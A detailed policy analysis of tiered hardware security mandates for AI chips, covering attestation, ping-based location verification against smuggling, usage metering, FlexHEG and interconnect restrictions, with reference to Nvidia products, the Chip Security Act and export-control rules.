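Chipmakers often sell several products from one design. They may switch off some processing units, reduce the memory or lower the speed, and sell the result as a cheaper model. If the full design already contains a key store, secure boot and a signing circuit, the cheaper model can have them too, and the maker has already paid to design and test them.

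The circuits can be small. Ansari describes a proposed security block for checking signed licences that would need about 40,000 transistors, or about one two-millionth of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but a block ten times larger would still need only about one 200,000th of the H100's total.

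The RTX PRO 6000 suggests how a maker can enable such a function on existing silicon. Nvidia lists the card among the Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing in their hardware, but it added support to the Server Edition through a software release. The Workstation Edition uses the GB202 chip, according to Nvidia's architecture guide, and the Server Edition uses the same chip design. Any difference in what the two cards support may come from Nvidia's product and testing choices. A mandate could change those choices at modest cost, although the maker would still have to install a key in every card, keep the certificate system running and publish reference values for more products.

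The argument fails when a mid-range chip has its own design. The GB10 is a smaller chip that combines a Blackwell GPU with a central processor. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether it supports confidential computing like other Blackwell products. The answer was no, and the limit was specific to the GB10. Chips of the same generation therefore don't necessarily have the same security functions.

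Adding identity and attestation to a separate design has a fixed cost for engineering and testing. If that cost is $10 million, it adds $5 per chip for a maker that sells 2 million chips and $500 per chip for one that sells 20,000, which might be enough to drive the smaller maker out of the mid-range market. A drafter could give separate designs a longer transition period, or let small makers use a separate security chip on the same board. The second option is weaker because someone might be able to move the security chip to another board.

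### How ready each feature is

The second step on Ansari's four-step scale, "near-term", means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. A chip registry and attestation that builds on existing commercial security features are both near-term. Attestation that can withstand attacks by a state with the chip in its laboratory requires R&D.

The near-term rating for commercial attestation looks cautious. Ansari's category combines attestation with licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops when its permission expires. But a base tier needs only attestation's signed report, and Nvidia already sells chips that produce one.

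Software that verifies location by timing replies is also near-term, but a version with strong tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more years to reach enough of the chips in use. Limits on a chip's own connections rank lowest, as speculative, although limits on cluster size enforced from outside the chip are near-term.

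All these ratings depend on who is trying to cheat. Nvidia built its security features mainly for cloud computing, where a customer wants protection from the operator or from other customers. Under a mandate, the person trying to cheat may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it for years. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of Nvidia's protection.

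Ansari sorts potential cheaters into three groups. Commercial firms will mostly try to alter firmware or exploit software flaws, which secure boot and signed firmware can largely prevent. Well-funded criminal or armed groups could measure a chip's power use to work out its key, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. States could open chips and edit their circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a state, but it might insert a weakness at the factory that affects a whole production run.

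In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the hardest case, a state determined to hide violations. They note that some on-chip security features are already common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity. But they conclude that it will probably remain possible to circumvent on-chip verification until researchers make substantial progress, including on openly reviewed designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing. O'Gara and colleagues also call robust anti-tamper techniques essential.

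These findings are a serious problem for an arms-control treaty but a smaller one for a mid-range tier. A reseller who wants to move 5,000 mid-range chips would have to extract 5,000 keys, and the chips may not be worth the effort. The main danger is a flaw that attackers could exploit on every chip. Intel's SGX, a protected area in its central processors, has had several damaging flaws, so a mandate should require makers to repair faulty firmware and revoke compromised certificates.

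Tiers can therefore differ in how strong a feature must be, as well as in whether it is required. Commercial attestation may be enough for mid-range chips, while the most powerful chips may need keys that survive laboratory attacks, or at least seals that show when someone has opened the package.

### An illustrative three-tier schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, not a summary of any existing rule. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The schedule omits performance boundaries, which a drafter has to justify separately.

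| Tier | Feature added | Purpose | Readiness | Reason for its tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: mid-range chips | Device identity and a registry entry | Distinguish each chip from every other | Identity on sale; registry near-term | Other features need it, and nobody can add the key later |
| 1: mid-range chips | Commercial attestation | Show that the firmware is approved | On sale for several Nvidia lines | Reveals little about the owner's work |
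| 2: high-end chips | Location verification by timed replies | Detect chips that have moved | Near-term | Smuggling is a greater concern, and the check reveals more about the owner |
| 3: most powerful chips | Tamper-resistant attestation | Resist owners with laboratory equipment | Requires R&D | The chips are worth an expensive attack |
| 3: most powerful chips | Usage metering | Check reports about large training runs | Requires R&D | Few owners do such training, and the record is sensitive |
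| 3: most powerful chips | Interconnect restriction, if justified | Limit the size of a cluster | Speculative on the chip | It reduces what the owner can do |

Location verification has its own tier because it is much closer to ready than metering. If the law required all the third tier's features on the first day, no maker could legally sell a chip in that tier. The law could instead make each duty begin a fixed period after an independent laboratory has shown that the feature works on a production chip. Until then, third-tier chips would carry the second tier's features, and their owners would face more frequent audits. The law could also require makers to include hardware for a future meter if they can specify it early enough.

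Features that exist separately may not work together. Nvidia's chips contain performance counters that a designer might adapt for metering, but Nertney and Mandakolathur report that full confidential mode switches them off because they could reveal what a customer is running. A third-tier chip would need a counter that gives a regulator the total usage without exposing the details of the customer's workload.

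The security of connections between chips has improved faster than some of the literature suggests. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described eight-GPU systems in August 2025, although only the Blackwell version encrypts the direct links between the GPUs. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that Vera Rubin extends the protection to a full rack. Nvidia has also added attestation to network cards and to the switch that connects its GPUs. These changes matter little in the first tier, where each chip can report separately, but in the third tier they could help a verifier establish which chips are working together.

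### The serial-number objection

Critics could reasonably say that a first tier without location checks is only an expensive serial number. A smuggled chip could still prove that it is genuine, but that wouldn't help officials find it.

A German company could register 1,000 mid-range chips and secretly sell 300 of them. If the rule relies on serial numbers, the company can hide the sale by sending officials a list of all 1,000 numbers, or by putting copied labels on 300 worthless cards before an inspection. Under a rule that requires attestation, the verifier sends 1,000 random numbers and receives only 700 valid replies, because the company no longer has the keys for the other 300 chips. The same check would also expose theft and let an inspector count the chips in a large installation without opening every server.

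This works only if the buyer doesn't help with the smuggling. If the 300 chips are still connected to the internet, the German company can forward the random numbers to them and pass the signed replies back. All 1,000 chips then appear to be present, because the signatures are genuine. Without a time limit on the replies, the verifier cannot tell that 300 of the replies came from another country. The objection is therefore right about smuggling by cooperating companies, which may be the most important kind.

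Even so, the first tier allows later checks that serial numbers don't. If a government becomes worried about mid-range chips, it can require a firmware update that adds timed location replies, and attestation will show which chips have installed it. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that because new hardware takes years to reach the market, early work on hardware features gives governments tools they can later choose whether to use.

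Identity and attestation are a sensible minimum for mid-range chips if the government mainly wants an inventory and the ability to add checks later. If it already has good evidence that smugglers are moving these chips in bulk, it should put the software location check in the first tier and merge the first two tiers of the schedule.

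## Location verification and usage metering for the top tier

Attestation can't detect whether the German company is forwarding the verifier's random numbers to chips it has secretly sold, but timing the chips' replies can. If those chips are now in Shenzhen, about 9,000 km from Frankfurt, a signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light, whereas a chip in Frankfurt could answer a nearby server in a few milliseconds.

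Location checks show where a chip is, but measuring how much computing it has done takes a usage meter, which is much further from ready. Chipmakers could probably add timed location checks to existing chips through firmware, while a trustworthy meter probably needs new hardware.

### From a reply time to a distance

Specialists call the timed check ping-based or delay-based location verification. It has four steps:

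1. A server at a known location, or landmark, starts a timer and sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the maker's certificate.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km in empty space. If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms in each direction. The chip is therefore within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km if the signal travelled through fibre, and within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km however it travelled. The second figure is safer because an owner could send the signal part of the way by radio, and radio waves in air move at almost the speed of light. However, it is less precise, since it gives a circle with 2.25 times the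 area.

An honest chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. For example, if a chip is 300 km away by fibre and takes 4 ms to sign, its reply would arrive after 7 ms, and the speed-of-light formula would place it within 1,050 km. The server can reduce the effect of network congestion by sending a hundred challenges and using the fastest reply.

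An owner can also slow the replies on purpose, but this only increases the chip's maximum possible distance, so it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Frankfurt.

Some systems are easier to fool because they estimate a chip's distance from how long signals usually take over the internet. For example, a system might estimate 500 km from a 10 ms delay because that is the typical distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that an adversary could use dark fibre, which is spare cable without the usual congestion and detours. Signals could then travel faster than usual, making a chip seem closer than it is. A mandate can avoid this problem by requiring systems to calculate the maximum possible distance from the physical limit on signal speed, although this gives a less precise answer.

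### What more servers add

A single server can only place the chip inside a circle. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 ms could come from a chip in Surabaya, Indonesia, almost 1,400 km away. If the same chip also answers a server in Bangkok within 12 ms, it must be within 1,800 km of Bangkok, which rules out Surabaya, about 2,700 km away. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, and each additional server can shrink that area.

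Export enforcement often needs less than this. China's island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to Singapore within 13 ms can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. IAPS thinks this narrow check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, whereas finding a chip anywhere in the world still has unresolved problems. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require only the narrow check. A timed reply might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia, but that text wouldn't require it to.

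Timing is less useful for verifying a chip's location near the border of an embargoed country. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply within about 0.9 ms to rule out that the chip is in China. Signing the reply might alone take longer than that. A rule that relies on timing therefore needs another method, such as inspections, for data centers near such a border.

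Other ways of finding a device are more precise but easier to fool, as the think tank's comparison shows.

| Method | Typical precision | Extra hardware | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3–100 m | A receiver | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and reception is poor indoors |
| Nearby cell towers or wifi | 50–500 m | Usually an antenna | Relies on insecure public infrastructure |
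| Timed replies | 10–1,000 km | Probably none | Coarse, and needs a network of secure servers |

For a smuggling check, the coarse method is the best of the three. It can also suit honest owners better, since they may not want to reveal the exact address of a data center.

### Chips that don't reply

A chip can't respond to a location check without both power and a network connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timed checks offer little visibility during shipping and storage, so a chip could disappear between the port and the data center before its first check.

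A mobile network can refuse service to a phone whose identification number is on a list of stolen devices. This works because a phone is of little use without a network. An AI chip, however, can train a model in a building with no outside connection, so its owner loses little by disconnecting it unless disconnecting has legal consequences.

If the law makes failed checks reportable, as the June text allows, a regulator has to expect many innocent failures. If 100,000 chips are checked daily and 0.1% are offline for maintenance, 100 chips will miss the check each day. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time is also ambiguous, because the owner may have moved the chip or a telecoms company may have rerouted its traffic.

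The near-term methods paper suggests starting with timed checks and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. A video call costs less, but an owner could stage the scene or fabricate it with AI. The extra cost of a visit seems justified for a rack of top-tier chips worth millions of dollars.

### Cost, and the case for starting with the fastest chips

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how location checks could improve enforcement of chip export controls. The center picked timed replies and physical inspections as the two best methods, and in a separate cost-benefit analysis it found timed replies more cost-effective. It concluded that the most effective system would probably combine timed replies with a small number of inspections.

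Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which is based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, dates the finding to September 2026 and describes timed replies as the cheapest option. CSET's claim is narrower because it compares timed replies only with inspections. A company's signed statement about its stock would presumably cost less than either, but would be weaker evidence.

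A small number of inspections can deter widespread cheating. Suppose 20 out of 100 data centers are faking their replies, and inspectors visit 5 at random. They have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one cheating site. If only one site is cheating, the chance falls to 5%, so inspectors also need tips, shipping records or odd reply times to guide them.

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system for timed checks would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which appears in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The later estimate may be higher because it assumes wider coverage. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $25 to $125 per chip per year, which is small beside the price of an H100. The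 estimate excludes the staff who would investigate failed checks, who may cost more than the servers.

Most of the sources expect that existing chips could support location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Some critics have called a quick timetable unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in the processors. The institute donates to Transformer's publisher, but a demonstration on H100s supports his view that no new silicon is necessary. One IAPS estimate is that a rollout could take as little as six months.

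Nvidia hasn't publicly endorsed the act's requirements. Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead in the House, said company representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account, according to Infobae.

Even if timed checks are cheap and need no new silicon, there are reasons to require them for top-tier chips before mid-range ones. A check costs about the same for any chip but protects more computing power on a fast one. Checking an H100 covers nearly four times as much capacity as checking a chip with a TPP of 4,000. Large projects are also harder to hide. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that timed checks are a particularly strong deterrent for big data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

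Starting with the top tier also gives officials time to learn how often compliant chips fail the check. If the failure rate is low, they can extend the requirement to lower tiers at little extra cost.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest existing product is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that Nvidia introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Its software on each server can read data but can't change the server's settings, so it can't switch off a chip in the wrong country.

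As Nvidia describes it, the service helps operators find faults and idle equipment. It monitors:

- power use, temperature and throttling, which is when a chip slows itself to stay within its limits;
- how busy each GPU is and how much data moves to and from its memory;
- memory errors, and the condition of the links between GPUs and of the wider network;
- the versions of drivers, firmware and basic system settings.

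The agent sends this information to an online service that Nvidia runs. Customers can view all their machines on one dashboard, grouped by the physical or cloud location they gave when enrolling them, and can download reports. Hopper chips get this monitoring too, but without attestation.

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) described a planned feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. It would be an optional software update that uses the chip's confidential-computing functions. Nvidia's May 2026 description of Fleet Intelligence covers integrity checks in detail but doesn't mention a timed location check.

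On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud firms ("neoclouds") outside the United States would have to use the service, and said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how location would be checked.

How easily a customer can lie about a chip's location depends on how Fleet Intelligence determines it. If it uses the location the customer entered when enrolling the server, a dishonest customer can leave that entry unchanged after selling the chip. Lying is much harder if a server sends a Blackwell chip a random number and times the signed reply. The November announcement is consistent with either method. Before accepting Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply with a mandate, a government should ask Nvidia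 to demonstrate the check on chips that inspectors have moved without telling the company where.

The service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about as many as a single frontier developer might use for training. The new requirement will raise that number, but it doesn't apply to US cloud firms or to any foreign buyer that isn't a neocloud. It therefore wouldn't cover a smuggler who buys through a shell company posing as a manufacturer.

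Customers may accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it makes chips easier to obtain. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the new US measures would slow sales to honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

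Nvidia's account of chip diversion has also changed. In early October, it described the known diversion of controlled products as insignificant, according to Infobae. On 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His testimony weakens the argument that diversion is too small a problem to justify location checks.

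### Tampering, and what a location can't show

A timed location check depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify key extraction as the main security problem. They think on-chip location checks probably need better protection against tampering, though they are considering governments that try to cheat on a treaty.

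Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, so that a stolen key would no longer be enough to impersonate it. They recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The idea is promising, but tests this small don't show how often the method would confuse two chips among 100,000, or whether a fingerprint stays stable as a chip ages.

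The keys in current chips are probably good enough for the first version of a mandate. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but notes that the hardware needs significant further research. Waiting for that hardware would leave most of today's chips unchecked. A registry also helps, because a cheater has to fake a consistent history for every chip it has moved.

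Joseph Hoefer, writing about the original bill in May 2025, objected to the whole approach. He argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) that simple location signals are easy to disable or to route through other networks. He is right that an owner can disable them. But routing a timed challenge through another network adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look near. His point about routing applies better to systems that infer a location from an internet address.

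Hoefer's stronger point is that a chip's location means little unless you know who controls the chip. Remote rentals in Malaysia expose the same gap. He also expects responsible companies to bear most of the cost while sophisticated smugglers evade the system. That is a good reason to limit the duty at first to chips important enough to justify the effort, and to reward owners who pass the checks with, for example, faster licences.

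### Why a meter has to add up many chips

Usage metering is meant to catch a different problem: a developer who keeps its chips exactly where it promised but trains a larger model than it reports. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations shows the scale. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 3.4 × 10^19 per day:

10^25 ÷ (3.4 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

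Reaching the threshold takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days. A single chip contributes roughly 10^21 operations in a month, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the reading from one meter is almost no use on its own. Someone has to collect readings from all the chips a developer uses, including rented ones, and work out which of them took part in the same training run.

### From performance counters to a trusted meter

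GPUs already contain performance counters, circuits that record events inside the chip. Engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly. They were not designed to provide evidence against the chip's owner, and they lack several things a trustworthy meter needs.

A usage meter first needs a suitable unit. A common "utilization" figure measures the share of time in which the GPU is doing any work, so a chip can be busy all day and perform few operations. A meter would have to count the operations themselves. It should probably also record their bit length, because TPP gives 8-bit and 16-bit operations different weights.

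A meter also needs a total that survives restarts and can only go up. An ordinary counter may reset to zero when the machine restarts, which would let an owner erase the record of a month's training with a reboot. With a permanent total, a chip that spends a month offline still shows that month's work at its next reading. This is an advantage over location checks, which can't reconstruct where a chip was while offline.

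Finally, the owner must not be able to alter the count, so the chip has to sign it and attest to the firmware that produced it. Nvidia describes signatures for Fleet Intelligence's integrity measurements but not for its activity data, so a regulator shouldn't treat its utilization figures as tamper-resistant.

A chipmaker could build a weak meter in firmware alone by reading the chip's existing performance counters and signing the result, and this might deter a company that fears fines. But Nvidia turns these counters off in full confidential mode, so the meter would stop working for the customers who most want privacy. A permanent usage total that attackers can't roll back probably needs dedicated circuits and protected memory, which means new silicon or a separate security processor.

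### Training or serving customers?

Even a perfect count of operations doesn't show what they were for. A cluster that answers customers' questions for a month may perform as many operations as one that trains a new model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks enough of it to establish that too little unexplained computing time remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, just enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. If the verifier confirms that 250,000 chip-days were used to serve customers, the remaining 50,000 are about a sixth of what the run would need. At that rate, though, the unexplained time would reach 300,000 chip-days after six months, so the law has to specify the period over which the verifier adds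 it up.

The verifier can check the entries by rerunning some of the declared work and comparing the results. Between two rival governments, this has to happen in a data center that both trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." A domestic regulator with legal powers over a company might find it easier. The verifier could also infer the type of work from outside signs such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a determined state, though it might be feasible if the verifier also gets temporary access to the code.

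### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), proposed by Petrie and colleagues in 2024, would put these checks beside the AI chip. A separate secure computer, called the guarantee processor, would monitor the chip and carry out governance functions. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the owner declared, which would help distinguish training from other uses. It could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

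A usage meter would fit this design well, since the guarantee processor can already observe the chip's activity and is hard for the owner to alter. The comparison with declared work could happen inside the enclosure, so a regulator would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model or the data.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of usage metering in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. If so, metering wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of GPUs. But the retrofit would require installing an enclosure around expensive equipment in working data centers. Owners will want to know how to repair a server, and who pays if the enclosure destroys a chip by mistake.

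FlexHEG would also need firmer legal support than a location check, because an enclosure designed to destroy the chip is hard to reconcile with the June amendment's disclaimer about mechanisms that hinder a chip. A drafter who wants FlexHEG should ask Congress for explicit authority.

### Why reviewers consider metering immature

A timed location check combines a key, a signature and an internet connection, all of which already work. Metering still needs a protected counter, an agreed unit and a way to interpret the total, and someone has to test them together against owners who want to cheat. These gaps are consistent with Ansari's rating of on-chip metering as still needing research and development.

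Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify some international agreements with existing hardware, but that others would require major investment in developing and installing new equipment. Scher and Thiergart say more bluntly that most of the approaches they survey need years of research before anyone can use them.

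They suggest greater access instead, such as inspections inside data centers. This suits the top tier, because few organisations run clusters large enough to reach 10^25 operations in a month or two. Until a trusted meter exists, a mandate could require those organisations to keep records of their large jobs and let an auditor compare the records with electricity bills, software logs and Fleet Intelligence data. A dishonest company could falsify some of this evidence, but making it all agree would be harder.

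### What a regulator loses by exempting mid-range chips

The consequences of leaving mid-range chips out are quite different for the two features.

| | Location verification | Usage metering |
|---|---|---|
| New silicon? | Probably not for a basic check; better hardware would make it harder to fool | Probably, or a separate guarantee processor |
| What is lost if mid-range chips lack it | Detection of smuggling with the owner's help | The computing done on those chips, which a developer could leave out of its total |
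| Can a regulator extend it later? | Yes, by firmware update, if the chip has a suitable key | Only with difficulty, by retrofit |

If only the fastest chips face location checks, some smugglers will switch to mid-range ones. Officials can then extend the firmware update to those chips, but they can't force it onto chips that have already been smuggled. Where smuggling is already common, that is a reason to set the performance threshold for location checks low from the start, even if it covers some chips that would never train a frontier model.

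The metering boundary deserves more caution than the location boundary, even though metering technology is less mature, because exempting mid-range chips from metering is harder to reverse. A regulator who later finds developers training on large numbers of unmetered chips may have to wait for owners to replace them. The exemption does seem less risky at first. A chip with a quarter of the H100's speed would need to work alongside about 40,000 others like it to reach 10^25 operations in 29 days, and slow connections between the chips would add to that time.

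## Interconnect restrictions: a duty of the top tier or the price of a lower one

Slow connections limit clusters of mid-range chips by accident, but a government could deliberately slow the connections of powerful chips. It could require an interconnect restriction on every top-tier chip, or it could offer a tier with lighter requirements to powerful chips that have one. The two policies would restrict different sets of chips and have different consequences if someone defeated the restriction.

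### Why training needs fast links

Training a large model creates two kinds of traffic between chips. The model is usually too big for one chip's memory, so developers split it across several chips, which pass partial results to each other at every layer. Developers also run many copies of the split model at once, each on different text. After each training step, the chips combine the corrections computed for each copy, called gradients, so that every copy starts the next step with the same weights.

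Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each gradient value takes 2 bytes. The full set of gradients is then 140 gigabytes (GB). A group of 256 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10^17 operations per second, and training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word. If the group processes 1 million tokens per step, the calculation takes:

6 × 70 billion × 1 million ÷ 10^17 ≈ 4 seconds

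If the group can send data to other groups at only 1 GB per second, sending the gradients takes at least 140 seconds, so the chips sit idle about 97% of the time. With a typical data-center network, which gives each H100 its own connection of about 50 GB per second, the same transfer could take a small fraction of a second. A larger model doesn't reduce the share of time spent idle, because the transfer and the calculation both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

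### A speed cap or a fixed set

The simplest restriction is a cap on each chip's connections. Nvidia lowered the link speed of its A800 and H800 to fit under an earlier export threshold. But a cap low enough to prevent a large training run would also stop eight chips in one server from sharing a model, as many ordinary customers need them to.

A fixed set avoids this problem by letting its chips exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside the set. The October 2023 export rule in the Federal Register gives an example with up to 256 AI accelerators, plus their central processors and network cards. The whole set could exchange no more than 1 GB per second with the outside world in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough to obstruct ordinary training, since each copy of the model must both send and receive gradients.

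The rule suggests that each device hold a private key in tamperproof silicon and use it to sign messages to the others. A complete design might work like this:

1. The maker gives every device a key and records which devices belong to the set.
2. Each device stores that list in protected memory.
3. At startup, the devices challenge each other and check the signed replies against the list.
4. Each device opens its fast links only to listed partners.
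5. All other traffic shares the 1 GB per second.

The design has to include the central processors and network cards because an owner could otherwise send data out through them. If the devices also encrypt their links after the check, an owner can't later insert an unlisted chip and read the traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections to verify which chips form a cluster and to limit their number. They note that encryption would also protect a developer's model from theft.

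Repairs are harder. If 5% of chips fail each year, a set of 256 needs about 13 replacements annually, and the maker has to authorise each one. An owner who reports a working chip as broken could receive a replacement and keep both. The maker should therefore remove the old chip's key from every device's list before it adds the new one.

### Two opposite uses

In the first use, the restriction is a duty. Every top-tier chip leaves the factory restricted, and a regulator lifts the limit for clusters it has licensed. One way to do this is *offline licensing*, in which the regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, the owner loads it, and the chip checks the signature without a network connection. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. A licence could also control only the fast links, so an unlicensed chip would still work by itself.

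*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that disables the whole chip. It estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support this within a year through a firmware update. A new chip design would take much longer. But a licence stored in firmware is only as secure as the firmware, and a licence that controls the links would also need a way to identify the approved partners.

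In the second use, accepting the restriction qualifies a chip for a lighter tier. A maker may sell an unrestricted chip and meet all the top tier's duties, or put the chip in a fixed set and meet fewer of them.

If interconnect restrictions are a duty of the top tier, they apply to an H100 but not to a mid-range chip. If they are a condition for entering a lower tier, an H100 limited to a fixed set of chips moves to a tier with lighter requirements, while H100s that stay in the top tier can join any cluster, subject to location checks and metering. The restricted chips are then all in the lower tier, so the mandate can't simply say that each tier includes every feature of the tiers below it.

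| | Duty of the top tier | Price of a lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Which powerful chips have the restriction | All of them | Only those whose makers choose it |
| What the top tier's owners need for a large cluster | A licence that lifts the restriction | Compliance with the tier's other duties |
| What the government must run | A licensing system for clusters | A certification system for chip designs |
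| If someone defeats the restriction | The top tier's other duties still apply | The chip is powerful but has only light duties |
| Best suited to | Preventing unlicensed training runs | Letting many buyers use powerful chips for smaller jobs |

The duty suits a government that wants to control who trains the largest models, even among its own companies. It also gives some protection against theft, because a stolen chip would lose its fast links when its licence ran out. But it makes every large developer dependent on a licensing office, and a mistake there could halt work across a data center. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would be a poor legal basis for the duty because of its disclaimer about mechanisms that hinder a chip.

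Letting a chip qualify for a lower tier if its interconnect is restricted suits a government that is mainly trying to avoid burdening hospitals, universities and small cloud firms that want fast chips but not giant clusters. It also doesn't require every maker to have a working design by the same date. The weakness is that the government relaxes its other checks because of this one feature, so the feature has to be more robust than it would in the top tier.

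### The 2023 request for comment

US officials first raised the idea publicly as a condition for removing chips from a controlled class. Question 2 of the October 2023 rule asked for technical solutions that would stop chips in classes 3A090 and 4A090 from being used together in large numbers to train powerful "dual-use" models (those with both civilian and military uses). Chips with such a solution could leave those classes, and their owners could still train models at a small or medium scale. The Commerce Department asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent. It also asked how long they would take to bring to market, how much that would cost, and whether anyone would buy them.

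The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, offered a "cautionary note" instead of a design. It argued that such mechanisms would harm US chipmakers well beyond the engineering costs, because foreign customers would worry about privacy and US surveillance. It also thought the mechanisms were highly unlikely to be able to track semiconductors, of which the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

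The trillion figure isn't a good objection to this proposal, which concerned only advanced AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate of those chips' share of production, and by that estimate a trillion chips would include fewer than 2.5 million of them. A fixed set also doesn't need to track anything, since it can enforce its limit without reporting to anyone.

The worry about customers is more serious. A foreign buyer can't easily confirm that a restricted chip has no hidden reporting function. The association said some foreign customers were already avoiding US products because they feared future export controls, even when the current rules didn't affect them. An exemption would at least give buyers something in return for accepting the feature, whereas a compulsory restriction would not.

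SIIA's *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) answered several of the department's questions but not this one. In its answer about cloud computing, however, it said cloud providers generally can't see what their customers run, because customer content is encrypted and the details of a training run are commercially sensitive. This is an argument for a fixed set, which limits the size of a training run without anyone having to inspect it, and a reason for caution about cluster licences that depend on a cloud firm's knowledge of its customers' work.

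*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND Corporation working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examined two possible solutions, the fixed set and offline licensing. A fixed set makes a chip less useful for large training runs, whoever owns it, whereas offline licensing lets someone withdraw permission from a particular chip and can stop it from working at all.

### Later proposals and the March 2026 draft

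The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and promise to exempt chips with those features from new export restrictions. The promise would give chipmakers a commercial reason to pay for research on the features.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives a more detailed version, with draft legal text. Under the January 2025 export rule, companies in many countries could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) in places where smuggling was a particular concern. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the higher limit.

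To earn the certificate, a chip would need either location verification or a way to throttle its performance, such as limiting its connections or revoking a licence. A maker could therefore qualify without throttling, but the chip would also have to resist tampering or show evidence of it. Location verification would count from 60 days after the rule's publication, and throttling from 10 months after it. Ten months seems optimistic for connection limits, because Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative.

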